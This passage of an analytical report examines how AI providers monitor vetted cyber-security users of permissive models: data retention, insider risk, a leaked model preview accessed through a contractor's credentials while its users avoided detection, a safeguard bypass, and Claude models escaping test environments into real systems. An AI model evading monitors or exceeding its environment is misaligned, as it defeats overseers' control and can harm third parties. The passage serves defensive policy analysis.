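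The redesign answers most of the privacy objection. It should also work well against a thief or a dishonest employee, because the customer knows what its staff are supposed to be doing and has good reason to act on an alert. It works badly if the attacker is the person who receives the alerts. It's unclear whether Anthropic could compare records that different customers hold, which it would need to do to recognise an operation spread over several companies.

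The temporary arrangement leaves a larger gap because, until the new system is ready, eligible companies can use Fable with no stored records. Exempt companies can also join the Cyber Verification Program and use its looser safeguards without storage, as long as the work is internal. Anthropic's *Covered Models* notes that real-time classifiers still check exempt customers' traffic to Fable, but offline review has no conversations to examine. Anthropic chooses these companies, so few are likely to be malicious, but someone who took over an employee's account at one of them would also avoid offline review.

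### Cloud partners and customers' own tools

Many customers reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and the stored records may then stay with the cloud company. The Cyber Verification Program normally requires human review of automated safety flags, which Amazon's service, Bedrock, doesn't yet support. For now, Anthropic's solution is to admit Bedrock customers only if they have an exemption from data retention, even though their activity leaves the least evidence. Customers of Google's Agent Platform have to turn on data sharing with Anthropic before they can use their looser safeguards.

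OpenAI faces the same difficulty. It warned in April that it might limit access to its permissive models on other companies' platforms, because there it has less direct knowledge of the user, the environment and the purpose of a request.

A customer's own tools can hide a different part of the activity. The provider sees what a tool sends to the model, but may not see what the tool does with the answer. A security product might send Mythos a piece of code and show its user only a finished patch. The user can't steer the model, which makes misuse harder, but Anthropic may not know who submitted the code or whether they own it. Anthropic has to trust the company that runs the product to check.

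Anthropic approves such products one at a time and doesn't yet accept any that let customers prompt the model. OpenAI's rules for GPT-5.5 were stricter and barred members from using trusted access in anything they offered to customers.

### Whether it recognises the activity as harmful

Vetting gives a monitor context that it lacks for ordinary users. The provider knows each vetted user's name, employer and approved purpose, so it can notice when a hospital's security team starts attacking a bank. Vetting should also keep out most attackers, although those who pass may be harder to detect than those it turns away.

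The most serious objection concerns insiders. A dishonest tester at an approved firm has permission to use offensive techniques, a believable reason for every request and a long history of sessions that look like attacks. Someone who takes over an honest tester's account gets the same advantages. A monitor could compare the tester's targets with the firm's client list if it had access to the list, but a tester who maintains the list could add a victim to it.

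The risk grows with the number of people who have access. David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, thought that thousands of people at Glasswing's first 40 or so companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). Suppose 200 organisations each give access to 25 people, and each person has a one in 10,000 chance per year of misusing it or losing it to someone who does. The chance of at least one such case in a year is

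1 − 0.9999^5000 ≈ 39%

Access to the Mythos preview leaked on the day Anthropic announced it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) recounts Bloomberg's report that members of a private online forum got in with the credentials of a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. They used details from a data breach at another company to work out where to find the model. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed source, but also saw screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems.

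The group reportedly avoided hacking tasks so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. If so, even a perfect detector of cyber misuse would have had nothing to flag. Catching the group would have required noticing that unauthorized people were using the account.

The Cyber Verification Program's security rules reduce this risk. Defense Access currently requires API keys to expire within seven days, which would prevent a thief from using one for three weeks, as a ShinyHunters affiliate did. From 15 December 2026, it will allow no API keys. These rules don't help against a dishonest employee or someone who controls an employee's computer.

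### Whether it does so in time

After several failures, Anthropic has recently shown how a monitor can act before harm occurs. In July it reported three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models were running without cyber safeguards, and an outside tester's environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. Nobody was misusing the models, but the incidents show what can happen without blocking or live monitoring. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but it generally reviewed only a sample of records afterwards.

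Anthropic then built a classifier that blocks a model's action before it runs if the model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. This is strong evidence that real-time monitoring is technically possible for models without ordinary safeguards, but monitoring vetted customers is harder. In most of these tests, any internet connection is a warning sign. But an authorised penetration test often has to use the internet and attack a real company, so detecting misuse requires knowing whether that company agreed.

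If real-time monitoring can't identify misuse, the provider has to rely on later review, which may come too late, as it did for the organisations that GTG-1002 broke into. The group that got into the Mythos preview was still using it two weeks after launch, when Bloomberg reported the leak. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards could add another delay, because the customer has to read an alert and decide how to respond.

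### Whether it can then end access

A provider can switch off a hosted model quickly. Anthropic received the US government's order at 5:21 pm on 12 June and announced the same day that it was disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

Cutting off only the intended users is harder. The order covered foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too. Similarly, a provider that suspects one tester at a large security firm may have to suspend the whole firm if it can't tell which sessions were the tester's. That could happen while the firm is helping a client through an attack.

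The threat of removal should deter vetted members more than ordinary users. An attacker can replace an ordinary account cheaply, but setting up another testing firm with a year-old registration, certified staff and a client reference takes much more time and money. This is probably the best argument that vetted access supports monitoring, because a dishonest member loses far more from a single detection than the holder of a fraudulent account does. The argument is weaker when the attacker has taken over an honest member's account, since the member bears most of the loss. Removal also cannot recover an exploit that the attacker has already saved elsewhere.

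### Why the US government withdrew Fable and Mythos

Doubts about Fable's safeguards very probably played a part in the June order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis at the time. The evidence therefore comes from Anthropic, press reports and the sequence of events.

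Anthropic says the order came after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, also attribute the order to fears that users could get around the safeguards. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a classifier against the reported technique and researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested it. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". The new classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often, which made Fable less useful to defenders.

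Safeguards may not fully explain the ban on foreign users, since Americans could use the bypass too, although the ban may simply reflect the limits of export-control law. Just Security also notes that some people suspected the government was singling out Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that no provider can prevent every bypass, so it makes serious ones hard to find and monitors usage so it can shut down any that succeed. It gave this as a reason for keeping customers' data for 30 days. The government still kept Fable offline until the new classifier was ready, which suggests that officials weren't willing to rely on later detection for a model open to everyone.

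The government was more willing to rely on vetting. On 26 June, it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable, to a small group of American cyber defenders and infrastructure providers it had approved. It cleared Fable several days later. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) records that OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, but only to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request.

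### Where the parties disagree

OpenAI and Anthropic present monitoring as one safeguard among several. OpenAI says no system can guarantee complete prevention of cyber misuse "without severely impacting defensive uses", and it combines monitoring with access controls and other measures. Anthropic takes a similar view. Both are expanding vetted access because they expect attackers to get comparable models eventually and want defenders to find flaws first.

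The Frontier Model Forum supports the same combination but avoids recommending specific policies. Its director, Chris Meserole, told Congress in June that giving defenders advanced abilities first was among the most effective responses to AI-enabled attacks, and cited Glasswing and Trusted Access for Cyber as examples (Meserole 2026, in *The AI Security Landscape*). He also recommended layered security and more sharing of threat information, which could help with attacks that no single provider can see in full. Anthropic and OpenAI are members of the Forum, so its praise for their programmes is not independent.

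Outside specialists are more doubtful that vetting will keep the wrong people out. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE after the Mythos leak that "access controls are a policy, not an architecture". Lindner went further, saying that China must already have the model if a random online forum could reach it. His reasoning is plausible, but he offered no direct evidence. Both men work for companies that sell security products.

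Independent research supports a narrower criticism. The findings of Brown and colleagues and of Sun, Zhao and colleagues on linking accounts support keeping records and identifying users, which vetted programmes generally do better than open access. They give less support to the exemptions from data retention, which remove much of the evidence that monitors that link accounts need.

The US government, which has criticized safeguards, now also helps review every new applicant for Anthropic's Specialized Access. Anthropic has promised it earlier access to new models and their safeguards for testing. Government review may catch hidden links to foreign intelligence services that a private company would struggle to find. It can do little about an approved employee who later becomes dishonest, so the provider still has to monitor what approved users do.
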